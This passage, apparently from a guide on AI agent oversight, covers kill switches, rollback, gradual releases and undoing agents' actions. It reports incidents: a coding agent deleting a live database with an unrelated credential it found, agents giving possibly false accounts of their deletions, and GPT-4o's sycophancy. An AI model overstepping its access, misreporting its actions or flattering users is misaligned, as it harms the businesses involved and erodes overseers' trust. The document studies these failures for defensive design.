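Someone with this authority has to be available whenever the agent is running. The European regulation requires compliance staff to be in contact at all times with someone who can use the kill function. Firms must also test their contact arrangements outside trading hours. An agent that pays refunds at 3 am needs the same cover, or an automatic cut-off strict enough to protect the retailer until morning. Most respondents in ISACA's survey didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI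 system, which suggests many companies haven't made such arrangements.

Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. Someone under pressure to clear a backlog may restart it too early, so the retailer could require approval from the engineer who repaired the fault and a supervisor from outside the engineering team. They should look for faulty jobs still in the queue and compare the agent's unfinished requests with the payment records to avoid paying a customer twice. California set a similar condition for Waymo, whose driverless cars can't return to the state's freeways until the company shows it has taken effective corrective action.

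### Carrying on without the agent

Employees will hesitate to stop an agent if the company can't work without it. Deciding every request by hand would take 100 hours of work a day, so the retailer would need the equivalent of just over four employees on duty around the clock. If it has moved the employees who could do this work to other jobs, it needs another plan for handling requests while the agent is stopped.

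The European regulation requires trading firms to plan for staff shortages and supplier failures, and for managing open orders and positions after a shutdown. The retailer could send customers an automatic message that refunds will take a few days longer, and have employees handle urgent cases first. If only the payment tool is faulty, the agent can keep preparing proposals while employees make the payments. If the agent's decisions are wrong, employees should decide from the order records, because its proposals will be wrong too.

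The retailer also has to plan for the backlog. Suppose the agent is off for two days, employees handle 500 requests a day, and 3,000 requests are waiting when it restarts. If nearly all of them end in refunds, the cap of 120 an hour leaves room for only about 37 old requests an hour on top of the new ones, so clearing the backlog would take more than three days. Someone will probably suggest removing the cap, but the retailer has the least reason to trust the agent right after a restart. Employees could instead keep helping until the backlog is gone.

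### What AI laws and standards require

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, which Hemingway quotes, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state". The provider has to design the system to make this possible. Halting in a safe state is more like a category 1 stop than like cutting the power.

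Two other articles support this one. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that investigators can trace what happened. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

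These duties don't apply yet, although Hemingway says regulators already expect a stop button. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that only decides on refunds for kettles probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that decides who gets a loan generally is.

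The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*. Under this framework, organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, assign responsibility for doing so, and make sure that people understand this responsibility. The framework doesn't set a maximum time for stopping a system, so a company could claim to follow it with a procedure that takes two days.

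Sixteen AI companies have agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below certain thresholds. After a summit in Seoul in May 2024, news reports said the companies had agreed to build a kill switch, but Hemingway points out that the published commitments never use the term. The agreement doesn't help a retailer stop an agent that is already sending wrong refunds.

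General law may require a stop sooner than the AI Act does. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that published incidents have made harm from agents foreseeable, and that a responsible director therefore couldn't authorise one without measures that limit its authority and let the company revoke it. This is a legal argument, not a court ruling, and they use it to support their own system for registering and controlling agents. Still, a retailer would find it hard to defend having no stop when one would have cost so little.

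Rules alone don't guarantee that companies will have a working stop. The market access rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, and Knight's compliance review had concluded that its controls met the requirements. In Europe, the kill-function rule has applied since 2018, but national regulators have differed in how they supervise automated trading. ESMA (2026) published guidance in February 2026 to make their supervision more consistent, including on pre-trade controls and testing.

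### Whether a kill switch can contain an incident

In the opinion article *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) calls the kill switch "dead" but says that containment isn't. This view is worth taking seriously because a stop can't recall an email or recover a payment. It may also come too late, since an agent making ten refunds a second can do $18,000 of damage in 12 seconds. And it may fail to reach a sub-agent or a job that another system has already accepted.

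For these reasons, a company should limit beforehand what the agent can do, but it still needs a switch. Permissions and caps limit the damage per hour, and the switch limits how long the damage continues. If the refund agent got into its loop, the retailer would lose $4.5 million in 50 minutes with a switch but no cap, or $432,000 a day with a cap but no switch. With both, it would lose at most $18,000.

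The objection is much stronger for leaks of private information. An agent could send a file of customers' addresses to a stranger in less than a second, and stopping it afterwards wouldn't bring the file back. For an agent with access to such data, the retailer should limit what the agent can read and send before it tries to make the switch faster.

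## Returning to an earlier version of the system

After stopping a faulty refund agent, the retailer can often return it to service by replacing the current model, prompt or configuration with an earlier one. This is called version rollback. If the agent began making mistakes after Monday's update, Sunday's version should decide the next request correctly, although the rollback does not reverse wrong refunds already paid. Rollback works only if the retailer knows exactly what Sunday's version consisted of and can still run it.

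### What a version consists of

An agent's behaviour depends on at least six parts. Restoring only some of them can leave the fault in place or create a new one.

| Part | In the refund agent | What can go wrong if this part isn't restored |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact model that replies | The old prompt may suit the new model badly |
| Prompt | The agent's written instructions | The agent may try to use a tool that the old software lacks |
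| Tools | Connections to the order and payment systems | The old prompt may describe fields that have since changed |
| Retrieved data | The returns policy | The agent may go on applying the 300-day draft |
| Memory | Notes from earlier requests | The agent may reuse conclusions it drew from the draft |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, permissions and caps | A refund cap raised for a sale may stay in place |

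Knight Capital's technicians increased the company's loss by restoring the old code on seven servers while incoming orders still carried the new setting.

A company that goes back to an old model should also go back to the prompt it tested with that model. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt that limited the length of replies, and released it alongside a wordy new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a test in which the instruction lowered the results of both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 by 3%. Anthropic now restricts model-specific instructions to the model they are meant for.

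A company that restores an earlier version of an agent can easily overlook the agent's memory. Suppose that while the draft policy was live, the refund agent saved a note that customers have 300 days to return goods. After the retailer restores the correct policy file, the agent may still follow its note. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory every time the agent adds to it. After a rollback, the agent can read only the snapshot that the user chose. Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a single session but doesn't restore what the agent has stored about a user across sessions. Restoring a whole snapshot also removes correct notes that the agent made later, such as a customer's new address.

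The retailer should list the exact version of each of the six parts in one numbered file and keep a copy of each part. It can then restore all six together. If it has tightened permissions since Sunday, however, it should keep the tighter ones.

### Releasing a new version gradually

A rollback is much quicker if the company prepares for it before the update. If its supplier offers exact model versions, the retailer should request one instead of using a general name that may later refer to a newer model. It should also keep the old version running, so that switching back only requires changing the setting that directs requests. Both versions must be able to read the same records, or the old one may fail on requests that the new one started.

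In a gradual release, also called a canary release, the new version gets a small share of requests, such as 5%, and the old version handles the rest. The retailer should compare the two versions over the same days, since a sale or a holiday changes the mix of requests. It should also assign each customer to one version at random, so that nobody gets contradictory answers from the two versions.

At 5%, the new version handles 100 requests a day, or about four an hour. With p₁ for the old version's error rate and p₂ for the new one's, the number of graded cases the retailer needs from each version is roughly:

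n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, known as 80% power. If the old version is wrong on 2% of requests, the results are:

| New error rate | Cases from each version | Time at a 5% share | Extra loss in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
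| 3% | 3,820 | 38 days | $5,700 |
| 4% | 1,140 | Over 11 days | $3,400 |
| 10% | 134 | 32 hours | $1,600 |
| 20% | 44 | 11 hours | $1,200 |

The losses are calculated on the assumption that every extra error is a wrong refund costing $150. If the retailer had released the 4% version to all customers, the extra errors would have cost $6,000 a day.

A larger share speeds up the comparison. At 50%, the retailer would have 1,140 cases from each version in just over a day, and the extra loss from a 4% error rate would still be about $3,400. But a serious fault would affect ten times as many customers as at 5% before anybody reacted. The retailer could therefore start at 5% for a day or two and then increase the share. Staff would also need 114 hours to grade the 2,280 cases at three minutes each.

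The retailer can look for subtle faults with much less work by testing the new version before the gradual release. The new version decides a full day's 2,000 requests without paying anything, while only the old version's decisions take effect. When both make the same decision, they are equally right or wrong, so staff need to grade only the disagreements. Suppose there are 80, and the new version is wrong in 60 of them and the old version in 20. The new version has made 40 more errors, a rise of two percentage points, and a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. Grading the 80 cases takes four hours. The retailer still needs the gradual release, because a double refund after a slow reply can appear only when the new version makes payments.

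The retailer should decide beforehand what will make it switch back. For example:

- It switches back immediately if the new version pays a stranger or pays any refund twice.
- It switches back if the new version makes three errors in its first 25 cases, which take about six hours to arrive.
- After 1,140 cases from each version, it compares the error rates once.

The rule of three errors in 25 would reject a version with a 20% error rate about 90% of the time, and one with the usual 2% error rate only about 1% of the time. It would reject a version with a 4% error rate only 8% of the time, so the retailer also needs the final comparison. If the old version made 23 errors in its 1,140 cases, the new one would have to make at least 39 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Running this test every day and acting on the first positive result would raise the chance of a false alarm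 from 5% to about 20%.

With 80% power, the retailer also has a one-in-five chance of missing a doubled error rate. If it doesn't urgently need the update, it could sensibly switch back on weaker evidence, such as 33 errors from the new version against 23 from the old one.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

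OpenAI had wanted to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. During training, OpenAI rewarded the model partly according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

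OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs on stored questions before a release, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It launched the new version because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

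The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Detecting the fault took longer than removing it, and some users had the faulty version for most of five days.

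More users in the A/B test wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The retailer would make the same mistake if it judged a new refund agent by customer satisfaction, because an agent that approved too many refunds would score very well.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's second post, Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers. That seems right in this case, though a company that cancelled every release that made someone uneasy would release very little. A tester's unease is a good reason to delay a release for a few days and build a test for the suspected fault.

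OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

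### When quality falls without a new model

Fixing the model version doesn't protect a company from every change. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic hadn't intended to change any model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains what happened:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a repair on 4 September.
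- On 25 August, a faulty configuration began to put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious errors into code. Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September.
- Also in late August, Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses each next word and removed a temporary repair from December 2024, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. The old repair had been hiding another fault, which sometimes made the software discard the most likely word. Anthropic rolled the change back for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

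Anthropic had run benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints contradicted each other because the faults affected different people. A follow-up message was likely to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much worse results than others. If the refund agent had run on Sonnet 4, a 0.8% fault would have affected about 16 requests a day, and the retailer could easily have mistaken the errors for ordinary ones.

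Similar problems occurred in Claude Code in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model works on a problem, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Users found the program less intelligent after the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the fault on 10 April. The instruction to write shorter replies was in place from 16 to 20 April. Anthropic's tests before release had found no decline, and only a broader set of tests revealed the 3% drop.

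InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one user still found the length instruction in the prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal. Though only one user's account, this is a good reason to test a supplier's repair before relying on it. Another user warned that a fault in automated work may only surface several tasks later, whereas people notice worse answers in a conversation.

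Sometimes an investigation finds no single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints about its coding agent. To narrow the search, the team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off). It found several small problems, including slightly worse results on older hardware and a fault that made the model change language in under 0.25% of sessions. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a timeline by the developer johnzfitch, describes another fault, which OpenAI had released on 1 October 2025. The developer reported its cause in January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings.

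The retailer can watch for such changes by running the same 100 graded requests through its live configuration every day, with payments disabled. At 50 cents a request, this costs $50 a day. If the agent normally has a 2% chance of error on each request, an alarm set at six or more errors would go off by chance about once every two months. It would catch a rise in the error rate to 10% on 94% of days, but a rise to 4% on only about one day in five.

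### Changes that suppliers make

A supplier can also change a product without renaming it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the model would give more focused answers and be more reliable with facts. Even if the changes were welcome, a company whose employees use ChatGPT for regular work would have to check whether their usual prompts still gave the same results.

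Suppliers eventually retire old versions, after which a company can no longer return to them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. A customer on OpenAI's developer forum complained that this was "without required notice".

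Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model (*Model deprecations*). On 30 September 2026, it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on 30 November. Requests to a retired model fail, whether they use its general name or its dated one. Cloud companies that resell models may set other dates, and DigitalOcean normally gives 14 days' notice.

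Suppose the retailer needs a week to test a replacement and 11 days to release it gradually. If the first replacement fails at the end of its release and the retailer has to try another, the two attempts take about five weeks. Anthropic's 60 days would be enough for both, while 14 days wouldn't cover even one.

Suppliers also withdraw other parts of a version. Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects requests that set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. An old configuration with that setting would produce an error instead of a refund decision. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to end on 30 November 2026, so customers had to move their prompts into their own software. The retailer should keep its own copies of its prompts, test cases and settings anyway.

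A company may depend on a model through another company's product. Make, an automation platform, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using two older Claude models would fail after that date unless customers chose a replacement. The retailer should ask its agent builder which models the product uses and who will replace them when they are retired.

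When it negotiates a contract, the retailer could ask for:

- at least 60 days' notice before a model retires;
- notice before any change to the model, prompt, tools or default settings;
- access to the previous version for at least 30 days after an update;
- the right to export its prompts, settings and the agent's memory.

A small retailer probably can't get special terms from a large model developer, but it may have more success with the company that built its agent. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its general shutdown date. Even the best contract allows for urgent safety changes, and advance notice doesn't help during an outage.

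The retailer could therefore keep an agent from a second supplier ready. It should check that this second agent doesn't depend on the same model as the first, since nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index relied on the same three model families. The second agent also needs its own tested prompt and narrow credentials. Running the full test plan on it every three months, at $1,900 a time, would cost $7,600 a year.

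If that is too expensive, employees can decide refunds by hand while the retailer finds a replacement. They will do this better if they stay in practice by deciding 50 requests a day without the agent. This takes two and a half hours a day, and the retailer can also use their decisions to check the agent's accuracy.

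## Undoing what an agent has already done

After restoring Sunday's version of the refund agent, the retailer still has to recover the money that Monday's version paid out, correct its records and tell the customers. How much of this it can do depends largely on what it set up before the fault, because many actions can't be undone unless somebody has built a way to undo them.

### The agent's memory and the outside world

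*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides the state of an agent's task into two parts. The internal state is the text and conclusions the agent has built up so far, which software can always restore by cutting the text back to an earlier point. The world state consists of files, bookings, payments and messages, and software can restore only some of it.

Restoring one part without the other can cause new errors. If an engineer resets the refund agent to the point just before a payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. The same can happen after a badly timed shutdown.

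### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them:

- Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file, and are harmless to repeat. The paper calls them "idempotent", a word that programmers normally use more broadly, for any action that has the same effect whether software runs it once or five times.
- Reversible actions have an exact opposite, as creating a file does.
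- Compensable actions have no exact opposite, but a further action can make the result acceptable. A traveller can cancel a booked ticket and pay a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

The refund agent's actions fall into all four classes:

| Action | Class | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order or read the policy | Harmless to repeat | Nothing to undo |
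| Mark a request as finished | Reversible | Mark it as open again |
| Issue store credit | Reversible until the customer spends it | Cancel the credit |
| Put a refund in a queue for later payment | Reversible until the payment goes out | Remove it from the queue |
| Pay a refund to the customer's card | Usually compensable | Charge the customer again |
| Email the customer about the decision | Usually compensable | Send a correction |
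| Pay a stranger who has since withdrawn the money | Irreversible in practice | None |
| Email one customer's address to another | Irreversible | None |

Some of these entries are debatable. Zhai and colleagues list a settled payment as irreversible, but "compensable" fits most refunds better, because the retailer knows its customers and can ask for the money back. They call a sent email compensable, while Anthropic calls emailing a customer irreversible. Both descriptions are reasonable, since nobody can unsend an email but a correction can make up for some mistakes. A correction is often good enough if the email gave a wrong amount, but it doesn't help if the email contained a stranger's address.

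An action's class can also change over time. A refund is reversible while it waits in a queue, compensable once the customer has it, and possibly irreversible once a stranger has spent it. The retailer should therefore record each method of undoing an action and how long that method works.

Zhai and colleagues measure how easily an agent's work can be undone with a reversibility ratio:

ρ = tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible / all available tools

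If the refund agent has five tools (look up an order, read the policy, mark a request, pay a refund and send an email), the first three are reversible and ρ is 0.6. The ratio is crude because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool and how much damage the tool can do, but it is useful for comparing two designs of the same agent. If the retailer held every payment and email in a queue for two hours, all five tools would be reversible during that time, and ρ would be 1.

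The paper argues that only different tools, such as a payment system with a cancel function, can make it easier to undo an action the agent has already taken. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't make the remaining ones easier to undo, so the retailer still has to plan for them.

### Snapshots, delays and staged changes

A snapshot is a copy of data at one moment. Software takes it before the agent starts work, or at regular intervals, and an engineer can restore it if something goes wrong. This works well for files and databases but, as with the agent's memory, restoring a snapshot also erases correct changes made since it was taken. If the retailer takes a snapshot at 10:00 and restores it at 10:40, it loses the records of about 56 refund requests and any new orders.

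The restored database would also show refunds that customers received during those 40 minutes as unpaid. A safer method is to load the snapshot next to the live database, find the damaged records and copy back only those. As after any stop, the retailer should check the payment records before it restarts the agent.

Delayed deletion, or "soft" deletion, is simpler. When somebody deletes a file, the software hides it and sets a date for erasing it permanently. Until then, anyone with the right permission can restore it. The delay therefore has to be longer than the company usually takes to notice a mistake, allowing for weekends if nobody checks then.

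Payments can also be held for a while so that staff can cancel the wrong ones. When the retailer took 50 minutes to stop an agent that was approving every request, 69 wrong refunds cost $10,400. If the payment system had held each refund and its email for two hours, all 69 would still have been in the queue. Staff could have cancelled them and decided the requests again in about three and a half hours, for $83. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since card refunds often take days anyway. The hold wouldn't prevent 20 wrong refunds scattered over a day unless a person or a rule checked the queue before the money went out.

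With staged changes, the agent prepares a list of proposed changes, and nothing takes effect until someone applies the list. Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software and databases, offers this for changes to servers. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's customers can compare the proposed state with the current one and discard individual changes before applying the list. For the retailer, reviewing refunds in a list would show patterns that are harder to see when approving them one at a time. An employee might approve a single late refund without much thought, but would easily notice 40 of them in a batch of 100.

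### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, which Railway hosted. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gives Railway's.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. The deletion required a token, a kind of credential, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task.

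Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single command, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. When Crane questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That reply may not be accurate, since the Replit agent's statement that its deletion couldn't be rolled back turned out to be false.

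Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway also stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, and Crane quotes Railway's documentation as stating that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy that PocketOS could recover was three months old.

PocketOS restored that copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them.

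More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed this. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

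Early reports that PocketOS's data was lost for good are wrong. The headline of *When AI Goes Really, Really Wrong*, for example, says that PocketOS "Lost All Its Data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) corrects the site's earlier story and says Railway restored the data "apparently in full". Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data back.

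The agent deleted the database on Friday 24 April 2026, though reports disagree about the date as well. Crane's post, published on 25 April, says the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" and calls 23 April the day before the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* puts the deletion on 25 April, and Leib also treats that Saturday as the day of the incident.

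Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full access and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that the screen for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious. Even the narrower tokens he describes don't restrict the software to one kind of action, such as changing domains, which was all PocketOS needed.

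Railway's *Changelog #0288* announces that volumes deleted through the programming interface now stay recoverable for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab says Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. He writes that the problem can't happen again, which is true of this command if someone notices within two days. But an agent with the database's password could still delete every row without deleting the volume. A company needs a copy of its data somewhere the agent's credentials don't work, ideally with a different supplier.

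The recovery took half an hour, but PocketOS needed most of two days to reach someone who could do it. It could have learned this in advance only by practising a recovery. The delay also added work, because any bookings that rental companies entered in the old copy over the weekend would have to be merged with the recovered data.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly deleted a finished season from a production server, erasing months of work.

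### Sagas and compensating actions

Snapshots and delays can't undo a payment that has already reached a customer. The retailer needs a compensating action, which offsets the payment without erasing it.

Databases normally treat a group of changes as one transaction. The database locks the records involved, makes the changes, and cancels all of them if any fails. During a long transaction, the locks keep other users waiting. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either all the short transactions succeed or compensating transactions make up for the ones that went through.

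Each step T in a saga has its own compensating action C. If step 5 fails, the software runs:

T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄, then C₄, C₃, C₂, C₁

Suppose the retailer pays refunds as soon as the delivery company confirms that the customer has sent the parcel, and the warehouse opens the parcel three days later. The refund of a $60 kettle might then be the following saga:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
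|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the refund on the order | Record that the retailer has reversed it |
| 2 | Add one kettle to the stock on sale | Take one kettle off the stock |
| 3 | Pay $60 to the customer's card | Charge the customer $60 |
| 4 | Email the customer that the refund is on its way | Email a correction |
| 5 | Open the parcel and accept the kettle | None, because it is the last step |

On Thursday, a warehouse worker opens the parcel and finds an old toaster. Step 5 has failed, so the software works backwards.

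The retailer begins with the email. It can't recall the first message, which may already have led the customer to buy another kettle. A second message can only explain that the parcel contained a toaster and that the retailer will charge the card again unless the kettle arrives within a week. An employee should read this message before it goes out, because the customer may have packed the wrong box by mistake and the retailer couldn't recall an accusation of fraud either.

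If the kettle doesn't arrive, the software charges the card $60. It then corrects the stock, then the order. The refund stays in the records, followed by an entry that reverses it, so an auditor can see both.

The reverse order matters where one step depends on another. The software needs the payment number stored on the customer's order to charge the customer, so it should do that before tidying up the order. The stock count depends on neither the email nor the payment, so the retailer should correct it on Thursday rather than spend a week offering a kettle it doesn't have.

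Changing the order of the original steps would avoid most of this trouble. Zhai and colleagues recommend postponing irreversible steps, and the retailer could open the parcel before paying or emailing anybody. If it found a toaster inside, dealing with it would cost almost nothing. But honest customers would wait three more days for their money, so the retailer might do this only for expensive items.

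### When undoing goes wrong

Other people can act on a wrong record before anyone corrects it. Suppose the kettle in the example was the last one in stock, and another customer bought it on Tuesday. On Thursday the software can correct the stock count, but the retailer has already sold a kettle it doesn't have. It has to cancel that order too, refund the second customer and apologise. Sagas are prone to this because they let other transactions run between their steps, rather than making them wait until the whole saga finishes.

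The retailer could prevent the second sale by locking the kettle until the warehouse opened the parcel. It can get the same result more easily by marking the kettle as "expected" and not putting it on sale yet. In general, the retailer should hide unfinished work from anyone who might rely on it.

Compensating actions can fail too. The customer's card may have expired, the bank may reject the charge, or the payment system may be down. The software should record each compensating action that succeeds, retry the ones that fail, and pass the case to an employee after a few attempts. Otherwise, a customer could receive an email about a charge that never happens, while the order record shows that the retailer has recovered the money.

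Sometimes a company shouldn't try to reverse an agent's mistake. If an employee spends ten minutes recovering a $5 overpayment, that costs the company $4 in wages, and it may lose a customer. A retailer could decide in advance to write off any overpayment under $20 and correct only its records.

The most dangerous failure is paying twice, which can happen when software restores an agent to an earlier checkpoint. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) discusses research on this problem. The restored agent generates its requests again, often slightly differently, so the payment system may treat them as new and pay again. An employee's approval of one payment may also authorise a second.

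An idempotency key, a unique label that the software attaches to each payment, is a common protection against paying twice. If a second request arrives with the same key, the payment system returns the result of the first one without paying again. The software around the agent should create the key, for example from the request number and the word "refund". If the model wrote the key, or if the software calculated it from the wording of the payment message, "Refund for kettle" and "Kettle refund" would count as two payments.

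The key also has to survive the restoration, so the payment system should keep it. If the retailer stores its keys in the database that it restores from a snapshot, the restoration erases the keys of recent payments. After any restoration, the software should give the agent the recorded results of its earlier payments and not let it repeat those payments.

### Systems that undo agents' work

Researchers have paid much less attention to undoing agents' actions than to improving their memory. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works, dated up to June 2026, on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 offered any kind of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often a system recovered after its data became corrupt, or what resources recovery took.

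The count of 27 combines three kinds of rollback: restoring an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. The survey doesn't count these separately, but describes the last as rarer still. The figure is approximate, because when two people independently labelled a sample, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. Such disagreements are far too small to explain the gap between 27 and 269, especially as the researchers had searched specifically for work on rollback.

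*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's internal state and its files together. The software saves a copy of both each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier point to return to and writes itself a note about what went wrong. The software restores both copies from that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks. After each failed attempt, the agent learned which requirement it had missed first. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, an agent that kept going completed 62.2% of the tasks, while one that could rewind completed 87.8%. On an existing set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

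The gain comes from undoing a mistake without losing the work done before it. In one task, the agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged, but a wrong setting made its program overwrite them. An agent that kept going tried to recreate the files and couldn't match the originals. Another started again from the beginning, which restored the files but discarded its finished repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and finished the task.

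When the software restored the agent's internal state but left the files as they were, the success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding.

These results apply to work within a folder of files. AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so it could restore the refund agent's notes but not the retailer's $60. The agent in the experiment also had a reliable check for errors. A refund agent often has no such check until a customer complains or an auditor looks at the case.

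Zhai and colleagues tested compensating actions on tasks such as planning an event, with simulated tools. Just after the agent had sent a proposal or made a booking, the user changed the instructions. Their software found the earliest action that conflicted with the new instructions, undid the work from that point and kept everything before it. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the results scored 3.07 out of 5, about the same as the 3.17 for undoing everything and starting over. The software discarded less than one completed step per task on average, while a full restart discarded 11.

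A smaller test with another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was less encouraging. The same method scored 2.07, compared with 2.48 for a full restart and 2.08 for ignoring the user's change. Careful undoing evidently gains little unless the agent can make a good new plan after the software has cleaned up.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two other systems that adapt sagas to agents more directly. In one of them, SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025), a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans a task, and the software runs them in reverse order if the task fails. Ding and colleagues add that separate agents check the work. But the model may write a compensating action that doesn't work, and the company may not find out until it needs that action. For a small set of actions like the refund agent's, employees can write and test the compensating actions themselves.

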